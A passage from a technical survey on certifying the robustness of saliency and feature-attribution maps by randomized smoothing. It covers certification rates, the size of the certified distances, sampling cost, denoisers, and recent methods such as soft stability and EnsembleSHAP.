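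A high rate of certified pixels doesn't make a map informative. When Vanilla Gradient was computed at the final convolutional layer, most pixels got certificates, but the maps showed a nearly constant grid. In a test with four pictures in a grid, these maps located the right picture no better than chance. At the input, fewer of Vanilla Gradient's pixels were certified, but the few certified as important were mostly in the right picture. RISE and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation struck the best balance between certification rate and localization, and deleting the pixels they certified as important sharply reduced the classifier's confidence.

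### How far these certificates reach

The certified distances are small. A shift of length 0.10 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image changes each value by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A shift of the same length could instead change a single value by about 26 steps. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks changed every value by up to 8 steps, which can amount to a distance of 12.

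*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only Euclidean balls. To cover a box, the ball must reach the box's corners. For an ImageNet image and a box of one brightness step, the corners are 1.5 away, which is ten standard deviations when σ = 0.15. The lower bound is then practically zero for any share that sampling could establish. Other kinds of noise can certify other shapes. According to Anani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2022) tightened the certificate for top features and extended it to other distance measures.

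Each certificate also applies to an altered map. Sparsified SmoothGrad discards the signs of the gradients and treats the highest-ranked feature in a noisy copy the same as one that barely makes the top 10 percent. An Integrated Gradients map reduced to important and unimportant pixels no longer satisfies completeness. Levine and colleagues argue that absolute sizes mean little because heatmaps nearly always show rescaled scores, and Anani and colleagues also argue that ranks matter most. That is reasonable for someone who only looks at the picture, but not for a user who needs to know how much each feature contributed to the class score.

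Sampling takes a lot of computation, but unlike with a mixed-integer solver, the user knows the amount in advance. Sparsified SmoothGrad takes 8,192 gradients per image, one for each noisy copy. Using a 50-step Integrated Gradients sum for each copy would raise that to 409,600. RISE used 6,000 masks per map, so 100 noisy copies would take 600,000 forward passes. Wang and Kong report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image, but with 100,000 copies that would mean more than 6,600 maps per second, so the figure probably refers to fewer copies. Sampling also runs on ImageNet networks that complete verifiers can't handle.

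If the maps varied less under noise, the certificates would be stronger without more samples. Xia and colleagues put a small trained denoiser before a fixed encoder and a correcting network after it, which makes the noisy outputs more alike and raises the certified similarity. They tested this on image encoders, not on saliency maps, and applying it to a map would mean explaining the combined network rather than the original encoder alone.

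Other recent work changes the property being certified or the model. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that earlier certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose soft stability, a probabilistic property that sampling can certify for any attribution method. They also report that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability than heavy smoothing. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, start from classifiers that combine predictions made on random subsets of the features. Their method reuses those predictions to score the features, which avoids most of the extra sampling, and it has a proven guarantee against attacks designed to leave the explanation unchanged. It works only for classifiers of that kind, so it doesn't certify an Integrated Gradients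 or SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network.
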